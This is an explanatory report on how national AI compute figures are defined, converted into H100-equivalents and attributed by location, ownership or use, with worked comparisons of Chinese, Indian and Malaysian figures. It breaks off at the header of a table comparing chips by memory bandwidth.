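# How Nations Count and Report AI Compute, and Why the Numbers Resist Verification

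## What a national AI compute figure measures

A national AI compute figure states how much computing capacity, or "compute," a country has for artificial intelligence. China's industry ministry publishes its figure in arithmetic operations per second. India's government counts chips. Independent researchers often convert all capacity into multiples of one well-known Nvidia chip. These measures are all meant to describe the same sort of equipment, and most of the problems with the numbers come from how that equipment works.

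### Chips, operations and precision

A modern AI model is mostly a very large set of numbers called weights. Training a model means adjusting the weights until its outputs are good. Running the trained model, called inference, means multiplying new inputs by the weights and adding up the results. Both require an enormous number of multiplications and additions. Most of the multiplications do not depend on one another, so a machine can do them at the same time.

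CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, defines AI chips as processors that are fast and efficient at AI calculations at the expense of speed and efficiency on others. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from the research group Epoch AI, lists Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium as the leading examples. Huawei's Ascend is the best-known Chinese design. Many people call all of these GPUs (graphics processing units) because Nvidia's AI chips descend from graphics chips. The same chip can usually do both training and inference, so a capacity figure doesn't show which one a country is doing.

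Chip makers state speed in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point number is a computer's version of a decimal number, and an operation is a single addition or multiplication. A TFLOPS is a trillion (10^12) operations per second, a PFLOPS is 10^15, and an EFLOPS is 10^18. The choice of prefix can make a familiar quantity hard to recognize. For example, Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reported that the country had 1.59 million PFLOPS of capacity at the end of 2025, or 1,590 EFLOPS.

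FLOP/s is a rate, easily confused with the total number of operations a job takes. Chips with a combined speed of 1 EFLOPS, running at full capacity for a day, perform 10^18 × 86,400 operations, or about 8.6 × 10^22. Some governments regulate AI models whose training took more than a set number of operations. National capacity figures are rates, so comparing them with such a threshold requires specifying how long the chips run.

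A chip's speed also depends on precision, the number of bits (zeros and ones) it uses to store each number. A 32-bit format has about 4.3 billion possible patterns, a 16-bit format has 65,536 and an 8-bit format has 256. Fewer bits make numbers coarser, but they also take less storage and less circuitry to process. AI developers have found that their models tolerate coarse numbers well. According to Epoch AI, common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and as a rough rule, halving the precision doubles a chip's speed.

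The effect on a national total is large. Suppose a country's chips add up to 100 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision. By the rough rule, the same chips come to about 200 EFLOPS at 8 bits, 400 at 4 bits, or 50 at 32 bits. An EFLOPS figure that doesn't state its precision could therefore be several times too high or too low, and the reader can't tell which.

These speeds are also peaks. Epoch AI's hardware database takes chip performance from the makers' datasheets, as is normal practice, and a datasheet gives the speed a chip would reach if its arithmetic units never had to wait for data. Real workloads never reach that speed. The Top500, a long-running ranking of supercomputers, therefore lists two speeds for each machine, a theoretical peak and the best result it achieved on a standard test. Measuring the achieved speed for a whole country would mean testing every data center in it.

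### From chips to data centers

A server typically holds eight AI chips, along with ordinary processors, memory and network equipment. Servers sit in racks, which are tall metal cabinets. A cluster is a group of racks connected by a network fast enough for the chips to work on one job together. The data center is the building that houses the equipment, including its power supply and cooling. Epoch AI estimates that one chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, so 100,000 chips need about 100 megawatts, not counting cooling.

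Countries can count at any of these levels, but the higher the level, the less the count reveals about compute. Global Times reported 13.73 million "standard racks" in China's computing facilities at the end of 2025, but that total doesn't show how many racks hold AI chips. Data centers differ even more. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei's AI data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, but a count of buildings would treat the two as equal.

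Adding up the chips is better, but the total does not show how they are grouped. Ten clusters in ten cities may have the same total FLOP/s as one big cluster and still be unable to train a model that the big one can, because a training job ordinarily cannot be spread across all ten.

### Who publishes figures, and why

Government ministries publish the best-known totals, but companies publish them too. China Daily's *Nation's AI rise seen boosting intelligent computing power* (2026) describes a report on China's capacity by the market research firm International Data Corp and Inspur Information, a Chinese server maker with a commercial interest in the growth it reports. International bodies have mostly worked on definitions and methods. Outside research groups make their own estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* calls public data on total capacity fragmented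 and incomplete, and describes filling the gaps from earnings reports, company disclosures, and analyst and press coverage.

Other institutions then reuse these estimates. Staff of the US Federal Reserve (2026) drew on Epoch AI's data and warned that the Chinese numbers are lower bounds, because they cover only verified systems and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. People who later copy the numbers can easily omit that warning.

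Governments most often count AI compute for industrial policy. India's press office, PIB, presents the national stock of GPUs as a way to open AI development beyond the few large institutions that could afford it, and gives the subsidized price as 65 rupees an hour. Governments also need compute figures for export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and judging whether the restrictions work requires an estimate of how many chips China has despite them. Forecasters of AI progress want the growth rate more than the total. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. Anyone who proposes a treaty to limit AI compute also needs a starting figure for each party.

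A figure produced for one of these purposes may be poorly suited to another. A ministry trying to attract investors has reason to count generously, but it would count differently if the figure were going to set its country's compute limit under a treaty.

### The OECD's attempt at a common measure

The effort to produce comparable figures began around the start of 2021, when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, set up a task force. Jack Clark, a member and former policy director at OpenAI, compared compute with electricity and oil in an interview with VentureBeat, saying it would be hard to build national or international policy around those resources without measuring them. Keith Strier of Nvidia, who led the task force, said that heads of government want to know how much AI infrastructure their country has, how that compares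 with other countries, and whether it is enough.

From the start, the plan excluded military computing, edge devices such as phones, and public cloud services such as Amazon's and Microsoft's. Leaving out the public cloud now looks like a serious omission, because Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Private companies were also not required to share anything.

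The OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023) reported as its central finding that no country had either sufficient data on its own AI compute or a plan for it. Many governments had written national AI strategies without checking whether they had the machines to carry them out. The blueprint's working definition of AI compute covered whole "stacks" of hardware and software that support AI work efficiently, including storage, memory, networks and the cloud. This definition was so broad that the expert group concluded it had not been possible to define a single unit for everything it covered.

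A survey for the blueprint drew 118 complete responses from people with some knowledge of AI compute. Only 27% said their organizations measured their compute capacity. Another 22% used some metrics but not regularly, 31% did not measure it, and 20% did not know. Because respondents answered for their organizations, the survey is not a census of governments, but it suggests that a ministry sending out a questionnaire in 2022 would have received many blank answers.

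Lacking a better measure, the OECD used the Top500 list of supercomputers as a proxy, and the ranking of countries depended heavily on what was counted. In November 2022, China had 162 machines on the list (32%) and the United States had 127 (25%). By total achieved speed, however, the United States had 44%, Japan 13% and China 11%. Neither ranking measured AI compute, since the list does not separate AI from other scientific computing and operators choose whether to enter their machines.

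In November 2026 Epoch AI updated its open databases of chip sales, chip imports and more than 180 chip models. In September 2026 China's industry ministry announced that it had achieved coordinated monitoring of computing power nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026).

### Three figures side by side

China's total was 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year. 周 and 赵 (2026) reported these figures for the state news agency Xinhua in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*, from an industry ministry official's press conference. India's government reports more than 38,000 GPUs in Digital India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support*. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The number of H100-equivalents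 in a mixed stock of chips is the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same peak speed.

| Source | Figure | What it covers | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry ministry, in 周 and 赵 | 2,592 EFLOPS | China's "intelligent computing power"; no precision given | End of September 2026 |
| Digital India | More than 38,000 GPUs | Chips "onboarded" to a government-subsidized pool | Page updated November 5, 2026 |
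| Epoch AI | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Chips smuggled into China, roughly a third of its total compute | Through the end of 2025 |

The ratio of 660,000 to 38,000 does not show that smuggling alone has brought China 17 times India's AI compute. The Indian number covers one public program and leaves out compute that private companies run for themselves. It also counts different kinds of chips equally. *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that the program's first round alone was for 18,693 GPUs, of which 12,896 were Nvidia H100s and the rest included the newer H200 and two AMD models. An official explaining the bidding used hourly rates of 168 rupees for an AMD chip and 57 for an Intel one. Price is a poor guide to speed, but a threefold gap suggests that the chips are not interchangeable.

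The ambiguity of the word "onboarded" is another difficulty. Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission* reports that about 17,300 of the 34,333 GPUs the government had approved were in place in June 2025. A reader could have cited either number for India at that point, though one was about twice the other.

China's official total and Epoch AI's estimate concern the same country, but they are still hard to compare. If the 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled compute are about a third of China's compute, the total would be near 2 million. Converting the official 2,592 EFLOPS into H100-equivalents requires knowing the numerical precision, which the ministry's announcement doesn't state. The figures are also dated nine months apart, and China's official total had grown to almost two and a half times its size in a year.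 Epoch AI's smuggling estimate covers only chips and servers that entered China, not the computing that Chinese customers rent in data centers abroad, and its range extends from less than half the central figure to more than double it.

Readers can ask six questions about a national compute figure. First, does it cover the government's own compute, all compute in the country, or all compute that the country's companies own or rent anywhere? The OECD let governments decide whether a foreign company's data center counts as domestic. Second, which chips does it include, and are older models, ordinary processors or phones among them? Third, what is the unit, and if it is FLOP/s or H100-equivalents, at what precision? Fourth, have the chips been approved, ordered, received or installed? Even installed chips may be idle. Fifth, on what date was the figure true? The date on the page is a weak guide,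 since India's page from November 2026 has about the same number that a minister gave parliament in March, which IANS (2026) reported as 38,231. Sixth, did the publisher count chips, collect returns from operators, estimate from sales, or copy the number from somebody else?

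## Deciding whose compute and which chips to count

A chip can be located in one country, owned by a company from a second and used by a company from a third. Whoever compiles a national figure has to decide which country the chip counts toward and which kinds of chips to count.

A project in Malaysia shows why it is hard to decide whose compute to count. The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, was deploying the chips there. According to W.Media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia*, a cloud company called Aolani acquires the chips and ByteDance uses them. The chips therefore count as Malaysia's by location, China's by use, and Aolani's home country's by ownership. Each B200 has the peak speed of roughly 2.3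 to 2.5 H100s, so the 36,000 chips equal between 80,000 and 90,000 H100s. Most of the $2.5 billion project was probably still a plan when the story appeared, since Aolani said it was then operating about $100 million worth of hardware.

World totals become unreliable when countries count chips on different bases. If Malaysia counts by location and China by use, the same 36,000 chips are counted twice. If Malaysia counts only chips that Malaysian companies own and China counts only chips located in China, the 36,000 may not be counted at all.

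### Where the chips stand

Location matters most for legal control. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) explains that international law lets a state exercise jurisdiction over conduct on its territory, and governments commonly invoke this "territorial principle" for data centers. A government can also send inspectors to a building inside its borders or cut off the electricity, which it ordinarily can't do abroad.

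The best-known shares by location come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), for which Pilz, Sanders and colleagues searched company announcements, supercomputer rankings and other public sources. They added up the peak speeds of the large AI systems they found and gave the United States about 75% of the total and China 15%, as of March 2025. They estimate that their dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but they think the overall distribution is broadly representative. Their coverage is uneven, partly because some companies, such as Google, publish little about where their chips are. They also left out systems less than 1% as fast as the leading machine of the time, which understates the share of any country that spreads its chips over many small clusters.

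Other people have since changed what the 75% means. Epoch AI wrote that the United States "contains" about three-quarters of global GPU cluster performance. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, says the United States "controls" about 75% of frontier AI compute, citing Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve. But hosting a machine isn't the same as controlling it, and Pilz and colleagues had cautioned that location does not necessarily determine who uses a system, because customers can reach many systems through the cloud.

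Some published country totals cannot be right under any counting method. Voronoi (2025), a data graphics site, put the United States at 39.6 million H100-equivalents and the United Arab Emirates at more than 23 million. Both figures exceed Epoch AI's estimate of total worldwide sales by chip makers through the end of 2025, which is roughly 20 million. Voronoi also gave the Emirates only about 188,000 chips, so each would have to be equivalent to more than 120 H100s. The total may include planned data centers.

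### Who owns them

Counting compute by owner works better for questions about profit and influence, because the owner collects the rent and decides, within the law, who may rent. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future, argues that foreign governments and companies would hesitate to cut off a continent that owns a meaningful share of the world's AI compute.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Another Epoch AI release put their combined share at about two-thirds, up from around 60%. The difference of a few points may come from revised data or rounding. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reported that Google alone held about a quarter of the world's compute. All Chinese companies together held just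 over 5%. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled during 2025, so shares from the end of that year may already be well out of date.

The Chinese share leaves out smuggled chips and anything that Chinese companies rent abroad. It is just over 5% of 20 million H100-equivalents, or a little more than 1 million. Adding the central smuggling estimate of 660,000 would raise the share to between 8% and 9%.

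That is still far below China's 15% share by location. Counting by owner instead of location probably explains little of the gap, because most chips belonging to Chinese companies are likely in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. More likely explanations are the partial sample behind the location figure and the difference in dates, since China's share of ownership has been falling. The choice of chips may also contribute, because the ownership data includes Huawei but no other Chinese chip designer.

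Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company that rents them out. When a technology company shares ownership of a data center with a developer or outside investors, Epoch AI may credit the technology company with all of it, and it applies no strict legal or financial test. Totals based on company balance sheets would be different, for instance for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which shares ownership of some of its data centers. "China" in this dataset means companies from mainland China and does not imply state ownership.

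An American cloud company's data center in the Gulf belongs to the host country by location and to the United States by ownership, and both governments have a legal claim on it. The American claim rests on the "nationality principle," which lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies abroad. To see how often such claims overlap, Richardson and colleagues collected 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which made up 48% of the total investment value. Chinese companies operated 8%, which made up 5% of the value.

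These numbers are rough. Few projects disclose their chips, so the researchers used money as a stand-in for compute, and they could not identify an operator for projects worth 36% of the total. They also warn that a legal claim is not the same as control, because a government may still need the company's cooperation or another state's agreement to act on its claim.

The United States has a further hold on the Gulf through chips. According to The Decoder, the US government made G42, an Emirati AI company, give up its holdings in ByteDance and other Chinese firms. G42 otherwise risked losing its supply of Nvidia chips and a planned $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft. *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), a study from Oxford and Aalto universities, looks at the chip vendor's nationality as well as location and ownership. The vendor's nationality helps show who could cut off supplies, but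 it is a poor way to compare countries because it assigns nearly all compute to the United States. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes over 60% of the world's AI compute to Nvidia, much of the rest to Google and Amazon, and a small share to Huawei.

### Who uses them

What a country's AI developers can build depends on the compute they can use, regardless of who owns it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Counting compute by owner would therefore attribute almost none to two of the leading developers.

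Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published on September 9, gives the newest figures on use, which are estimates for five developers at the end of 2025. xAI is now part of SpaceX and is called SpaceXAI.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
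| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The central estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) had concluded that these five developers probably had less than half of the world's compute. The share depends on how many of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold were running. If chips take three months to install, about 16 million were running and the five developers had 38%, compared with about 12 million and 51% if installation takes six months. CoreWeave reported installation times of about three months in May 2025 and weeks by the end of that year, which favors the lower share. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the rest, but it probably includes compute used by smaller developers, people running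 freely downloadable models, and the systems that choose which posts and advertisements to show.

Counting compute by use also requires a rule for services that two companies provide together. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run OpenAI's or Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts this compute for Anthropic, which pays for it, but not for OpenAI, which did not. This choice may change a developer's total by 10–25%. Epoch AI also tries to exclude Google's and Meta's advertising systems, though it admits that the separation is imprecise.

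A national figure also requires deciding which country a company's chips belong to. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and its parent company in California, so a compiler has to choose between Britain and the United States. Chips could also be counted by where the customers are. OpenAI serves around a billion people worldwide, so this method would spread its chips over much of the world, and only OpenAI has the records needed to apply it.

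Chips can change users without changing location or owner. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to its competitor Anthropic, along with part of Colossus 2. A count by location or ownership would show no change.

Chinese use of foreign chips is the largest gap in these figures. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reported that Alibaba and ByteDance increasingly train their most advanced models in Southeast Asia, on hardware leased from non-Chinese operators. Nobody seems to have a good total for this use. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives an upper bound of about 9 million H100-equivalents, its estimate of all compute on the world's rental market. That is more than eight times what Chinese companies own, according to Epoch AI's data. The true figure must be far lower, since OpenAI and Anthropic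 rent from the same market.

Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a US bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would extend the legal definition of an export to cover remote access to compute. If the government then issued rules under it, cloud companies would have to check who their customers and end users were. Their records could support a proper count of compute use by nationality, at least for officials who could see them.

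Location is the best default basis for a general-purpose national figure, because a chip is in only one place at a time and an outsider has some chance of checking where. Reports can list figures on ownership and use alongside the location count, but should not add them to it.

### Which chips belong in the count

Someone counting chips can classify them by what they can do or by what they are doing now. Pilz and colleagues mostly used the first approach. They accepted any chip in an existing database of machine learning hardware, and for other chips they looked for four things: support for number formats common in AI training, dedicated circuits for multiplying large tables of numbers, fast memory, and a record of having trained a notable model. The last depends on a chip's history, so it could exclude a new chip that nobody has yet used to train a notable model.

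Epoch AI's sales data, which underlies its ownership figures, uses a list of products instead. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) covers the main AI chips of Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, but excludes gaming cards and chips for self-driving cars. It also sets sales of Nvidia's L40, a lower-grade data center chip, to zero for lack of information. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2–3 billion for 2023, or 5–8% of Nvidia's computing revenue in roughly the same year, so the omission is probably small but not negligible.

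Gaming cards are harder to exclude because some AI practitioners use them. Most of the cards run games in people's homes, though, and a seller's records don't show which ones are used for AI. Leaving them out makes sense for the United States. In a country that has trouble buying better chips, gaming cards may do more of the AI work, so counting them separately would be worth the effort.

Older chips affect a count of units much more than a count of computing power. In data from You and colleagues, an A100, Nvidia's leading chip before the H100, is worth about a third of an H100, and about 16 of Google's TPU v3s equal one H100. The dataset starts in 2022 and so misses earlier chips, but their share shrinks quickly. If old chips make up 10% of a stock that then triples through new purchases, their share falls to about 3%. The dataset also overcounts, because it does not subtract chips that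 have failed or gone out of service.

Every AI server contains ordinary processors (CPUs), which add little to its AI speed but can distort a careless count. One of Nvidia's current racks holds 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, so a count of all "processors" would be 50% higher than a count of GPUs.

It is harder to decide whether to count chips designed for scientific computing. Much scientific work needs 64-bit numbers, which AI does not. *NVIDIA GTC 2025* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) describes how Nvidia removed many of the 64-bit circuits from its B300 chip to make room for 4-bit and 6-bit ones, so AI chips and scientific chips are becoming less alike. Many machines still fall between the two. The US government's El Capitan supercomputer has about 44,500 AMD MI300A chips, which AMD designed more for scientific work than for AI. You and colleagues include the MI300A in their AMD estimates. Including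 it seems right, because the owner of such a machine can switch it to AI without buying anything.

### What one "GPU" is

Even with an agreed list of chips, two people can count the same rack and get different numbers. The smallest unit is the die, a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. One or more dies go into a package with their memory, and most people call this package a chip or a GPU. Nvidia's newest generation also includes the Vera Rubin "superchip," which TrendForce (2025) describes as one CPU and two Rubin GPUs, each with two dies. Two superchips make up a compute tray, which is roughly a server, and the trays slide into a rack.

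| Unit | Number in one Vera Rubin NVL72 rack |
|---|---|
| Dies | 144 |
| Packages | 72 |
| Superchips | 36 |
| Compute trays | 18 |

Nvidia has changed units more than once. When it announced this rack in March 2025, it called it the NVL144, after the number of dies. Patel and colleagues pointed out that the previous rack, the NVL72, also had 72 packages. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that by January 2026 Nvidia was counting packages again and had renamed the new rack NVL72. In the same month, NVIDIA (2026) announced that Microsoft's new sites would grow to "hundreds of thousands" of superchips. Every 100,000 superchips contain 200,000 packages and 400,000 dies.

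The most consequential case is a sales figure that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave in Washington on October 28, 2025. He said the company had already shipped 6 million Blackwells, the generation that includes the B200 and B300. A transcript on Investing.com, *NVIDIA at GTC October* (2025), quotes Huang as saying that each Blackwell has "two GPUs in it in one large package." The slide had a similar note in small print. Huang was therefore counting dies, and You and colleagues read the figure as 3 million packages, excluding sales to China.

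Nvidia's revenue supports their reading. The company earned a total of about $122 billion from Blackwell in its first large quarter and from all computing products in the following nine months. Six million packages would have cost about $198 billion at $33,000 each, the low end of the price range that You and colleagues use. Their model gives 2.54 million packages, about 15% below the three million that halving Huang's figure gives. They don't fully resolve this difference, but it is far smaller than a factor of two.

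Someone who missed the explanation could easily double the total. Investing.com's summary, printed above the transcript, mentions 6 million "units" but leaves out the two GPUs per package. A Blackwell package is worth about 2.5 H100s, so 3 million packages come to about 7.5 million H100-equivalents. Multiplying 6 million by 2.5 instead gives 15 million, three-quarters of all the AI compute that Epoch AI estimates the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025. Counting dies also doubles the apparent growth between generations. Huang compared 4 million GPUs over the life of the previous generation, Hopper, with 20 million Blackwell and early Rubin GPUs, and called it five times the growth. A Hopper package holds only one die, so in packages the comparison is 4 million with 10 million, or two and a half times.

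### Stating the scope

The remedy is to publish every total with a one-sentence statement of its scope and a table of quantities by chip model. The statement should give the date, how chips were assigned to the country, the products included, the unit and the smallest site counted. For Malaysia it might read: "Data center AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei, first sold in 2020 or later, counted as packages, at sites in Malaysia with at least 100 of them on December 31, 2026, whoever owns or rents them." Readers who prefer to count dies or drop the older models can use the table to recalculate the total. A count by ownership or use also needs a line on how joint ventures, rented chips and foreign subsidiaries are treated, because two careful people could otherwise count the same data center differently.

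## Converting different chips into one unit

A table of quantities by chip model becomes a single total once each model has a weight. The usual weight is the chip's peak speed relative to Nvidia's H100, and the formula is:

> H100-equivalents = sum over chip types of (number of chips × peak speed) ÷ (peak speed of an H100 at the same precision)

Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 TFLOP/s and the H100 at 989 TFLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic. By that measure, 10,000 A100s are worth 10,000 × 312 ÷ 989, or about 3,150 H100s. A stock of 10,000 A100s and 5,000 H100s therefore comes to about 8,150 H100-equivalents.

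Conversion can change a growth rate as well as a total. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. The roughly 800,000 chips shipped in the third quarter were each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, up from about 2 in the second. Converting Amazon's Trainium2 chips lowers the count, because You and colleagues rate each one at about two-thirds of an H100. The million that they expected at Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, by January 2026 come to about 660,000 H100-equivalents.

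### One chip, several speeds

Nvidia's datasheet for the H100 lists a different speed for each number format, so the choice of format can change the calculated total speed of an H100 fleet almost sixtyfold.

| Basis | One H100 (TFLOP/s) | 100,000 H100s (EFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FP32 | 67 | 6.7 |
| TF32, dense | 495 | 49 |
| FP16, dense | 989 | 99 |
| FP16, with sparsity | 1,979 | 198 |
| FP8, dense | 1,979 | 198 |
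| FP8, with sparsity | 3,958 | 396 |

The biggest gap in speed is between ordinary FP32 and the other formats. AI chips do most of their work in circuits that multiply whole tables of numbers at once, which Nvidia calls tensor cores. Ordinary FP32 arithmetic runs outside these circuits and is about 15 times slower than FP16. The rule of thumb that halving the precision doubles the speed holds only inside the tensor cores, which accept 32-bit numbers only in a shortened format called TF32. A country that switches its published figure from FP32 to FP16, as China has done, could therefore raise it up to fifteenfold without buying any chips.

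A speed quoted "with sparsity" assumes that half the numbers in one of the tables being multiplied are zero. If at least two in every four neighboring numbers are zero, the tensor cores can skip them, and the datasheet speed counts the skipped multiplications as if the chip had done them. Most AI models don't have zeros in this pattern, so the dense figure, which doesn't assume them, is the right one for a national total. Nvidia has often printed the sparse figure in the datasheet's main table and mentioned sparsity only in a footnote.

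Halving a sparse figure usually gives the dense one, but not always. Nvidia's B300 does 18,000 TFLOP/s at 4 bits with sparsity and 13,500 without, so halving the larger number would understate the chip's dense performance by a third.

The H100's speed at dense FP8 equals its speed at FP16 with sparsity. A ministry that reports 198 EFLOPS for 100,000 H100s could mean either, and even labeling the figure "FP16" would not rule out sparsity. Converting EFLOPS back to H100-equivalents is ambiguous for the same reason. China's 2,592 EFLOPS would be about 2.6 million H100-equivalents if the ministry means dense FP16, and half that if it means dense FP8 or sparse FP16.

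H100-equivalents avoid much of this trouble because the precision cancels out. The fleet comes to 100,000 H100-equivalents on every row of the table, as long as both speeds in the formula come from the same row. Mixing rows causes errors. For example, a B200 does 4,500 TFLOP/s at dense FP8, about 2.3 times as much as an H100, but dividing its sparse speed of 9,000 by the H100's dense speed would count it as 4.5 H100s.

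The H100 comes in several versions. The common one, Nvidia's SXM, does 989 TFLOP/s at dense FP16, but a version that plugs into an ordinary server slot does only about 756. Dividing by the slower version's speed would raise any total by 31%. A careful definition therefore states the unit's speed in TFLOP/s rather than relying on the chip's name.

### The definitions in use

Epoch AI's definition uses 8-bit speed. For its sales data, Epoch AI (You et al.) takes each chip's highest rating in any format of 8 bits or more and compares it with the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. For most recent chips, a 16-bit comparison would give nearly the same answer, because their 8-bit speed is twice their 16-bit speed, as is the H100's.

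Older chips without a faster 8-bit mode count for less when chips are converted into H100 equivalents by their 8-bit speed. Google's TPU v3 does about 123 TFLOP/s at 16 bits and has no faster mode. Epoch AI compares this with the H100's 8-bit speed, so 16 TPU v3s count as one H100. If both chips were compared at 16 bits, it would take only eight. Using the H100's 8-bit speed makes sense for someone who will run modern models that tolerate 8-bit numbers, but it halves the H100-equivalent count for a stock of these older chips.

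A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI, defines one H100-equivalent as 989 TFLOP/s at 16-bit precision, or a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 15,824.

US export rules define TPP as 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, where MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can do per second, in trillions. The formula includes the 2 because each step is two operations. Datasheets already count both, so a reader can just multiply the dense speed in TFLOP/s by the bit length. For an H100, this gives 989 × 16 = 15,824 at 16 bits and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 at 8 bits. The small difference is due to rounding.

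TPP is nearly the same at both precisions because a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long has the same product. Most chips behave this way because designers tend to build tensor cores that take in a fixed number of bits per cycle. In an example from the export rules, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16. This helps regulators because a company cannot get a lower score by quoting a different precision.

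Only some chips have the same TPP at 4 bits as at 8 and 16 bits. *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a set of pages from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, lists the B200 at 9,000 dense TFLOP/s at 4 bits and the newer B300 at 13,500. The B200 has a TPP of 36,000 at all three bit lengths. The B300 matches the B200's speed at 16 and 8 bits, but Nvidia made its 4-bit arithmetic 50% faster, which gives it a TPP of 54,000 at 4 bits. When a chip's TPP varies with bit length, the US rules use the highest value.

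MIRI's two ways of stating the unit therefore give different values for the B300, 2.3 H100s by 16-bit speed and 3.4 by its highest TPP. Epoch AI's rule also gives 2.3, because it ignores formats below 8 bits. Although the B300's maker redesigned the chip around 4-bit numbers, the H100 has no 4-bit mode, so the formula has no matching H100 speed to divide by. Dividing the B300's 4-bit speed by the H100's 8-bit speed would give 6.8, but that would compare two different kinds of arithmetic.

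### When the datasheet is missing or disputed

Epoch AI often leaves columns in its hardware database empty because the information is unavailable or does not apply. The problem with Huawei's Ascend chips, which matter most for any estimate of China's domestic capacity, is instead that several figures have been published.

The usual 16-bit speed for the Ascend 910B is 320 TFLOP/s, but You et al. found specifications for different variants ranging from 280 to 400. A fleet of 100,000 could therefore be equivalent to 28,000 to 40,000 H100s, even if the number of chips, which is disputed, were known exactly. The range for the newer 910C is much narrower, at 780 to 800 TFLOP/s, or about 80,000 H100-equivalents per 100,000 chips.

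Epoch AI's definition requires 8-bit speeds, for which there is less evidence. Published figures for the 910B range from 560 to 800 trillion operations per second. No figure is available for the 910C, so You and colleagues assume that its 8-bit speed is twice its 16-bit speed, as it is for the 910B. They then run a simulation that repeatedly draws speeds and chip counts at random from their ranges, and report the spread of the results. This is better than choosing 320 because it is the figure most people quote, although the simulation can't correct a mistaken assumption about the 910C.

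The 910B's 8-bit figures are for INT8, a whole-number format, while the H100's are for FP8, a floating-point format. INT8 is often adequate for running a finished model but less suitable for training one. Epoch AI's rule accepts both formats. Neither the 910B nor the A100 supports FP8, so anyone counting only floating-point speeds would have to compare their 16-bit speeds with the H100's 8-bit speed, which would halve their weight in the total.

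### A mixed fleet, counted two ways

All these definitions measure arithmetic. A chip also has to fetch numbers from its memory, and memory bandwidth, the amount of data it can read per second, varies between chips very differently from arithmetic speed.

The H20 is the clearest case. Nvidia designed it for China to fit under the US limits, with a peak speed of 148 TFLOP/s at FP16 and 296 at FP8, which give a TPP of 2,368. That is only 15% of an H100's arithmetic. But the H20 has 96 gigabytes (GB) of memory, compared with the H100's 80, and reads it at 4 terabytes per second (TB/s), compared with 3.35. Here is a fleet of 100,000 each of four Nvidia chips, with the 80 GB version of the A100:

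| Chip | Dense FP16 (TFLOP/s) | H100-equivalents by arithmetic | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | H100-equivalents by bandwidth |
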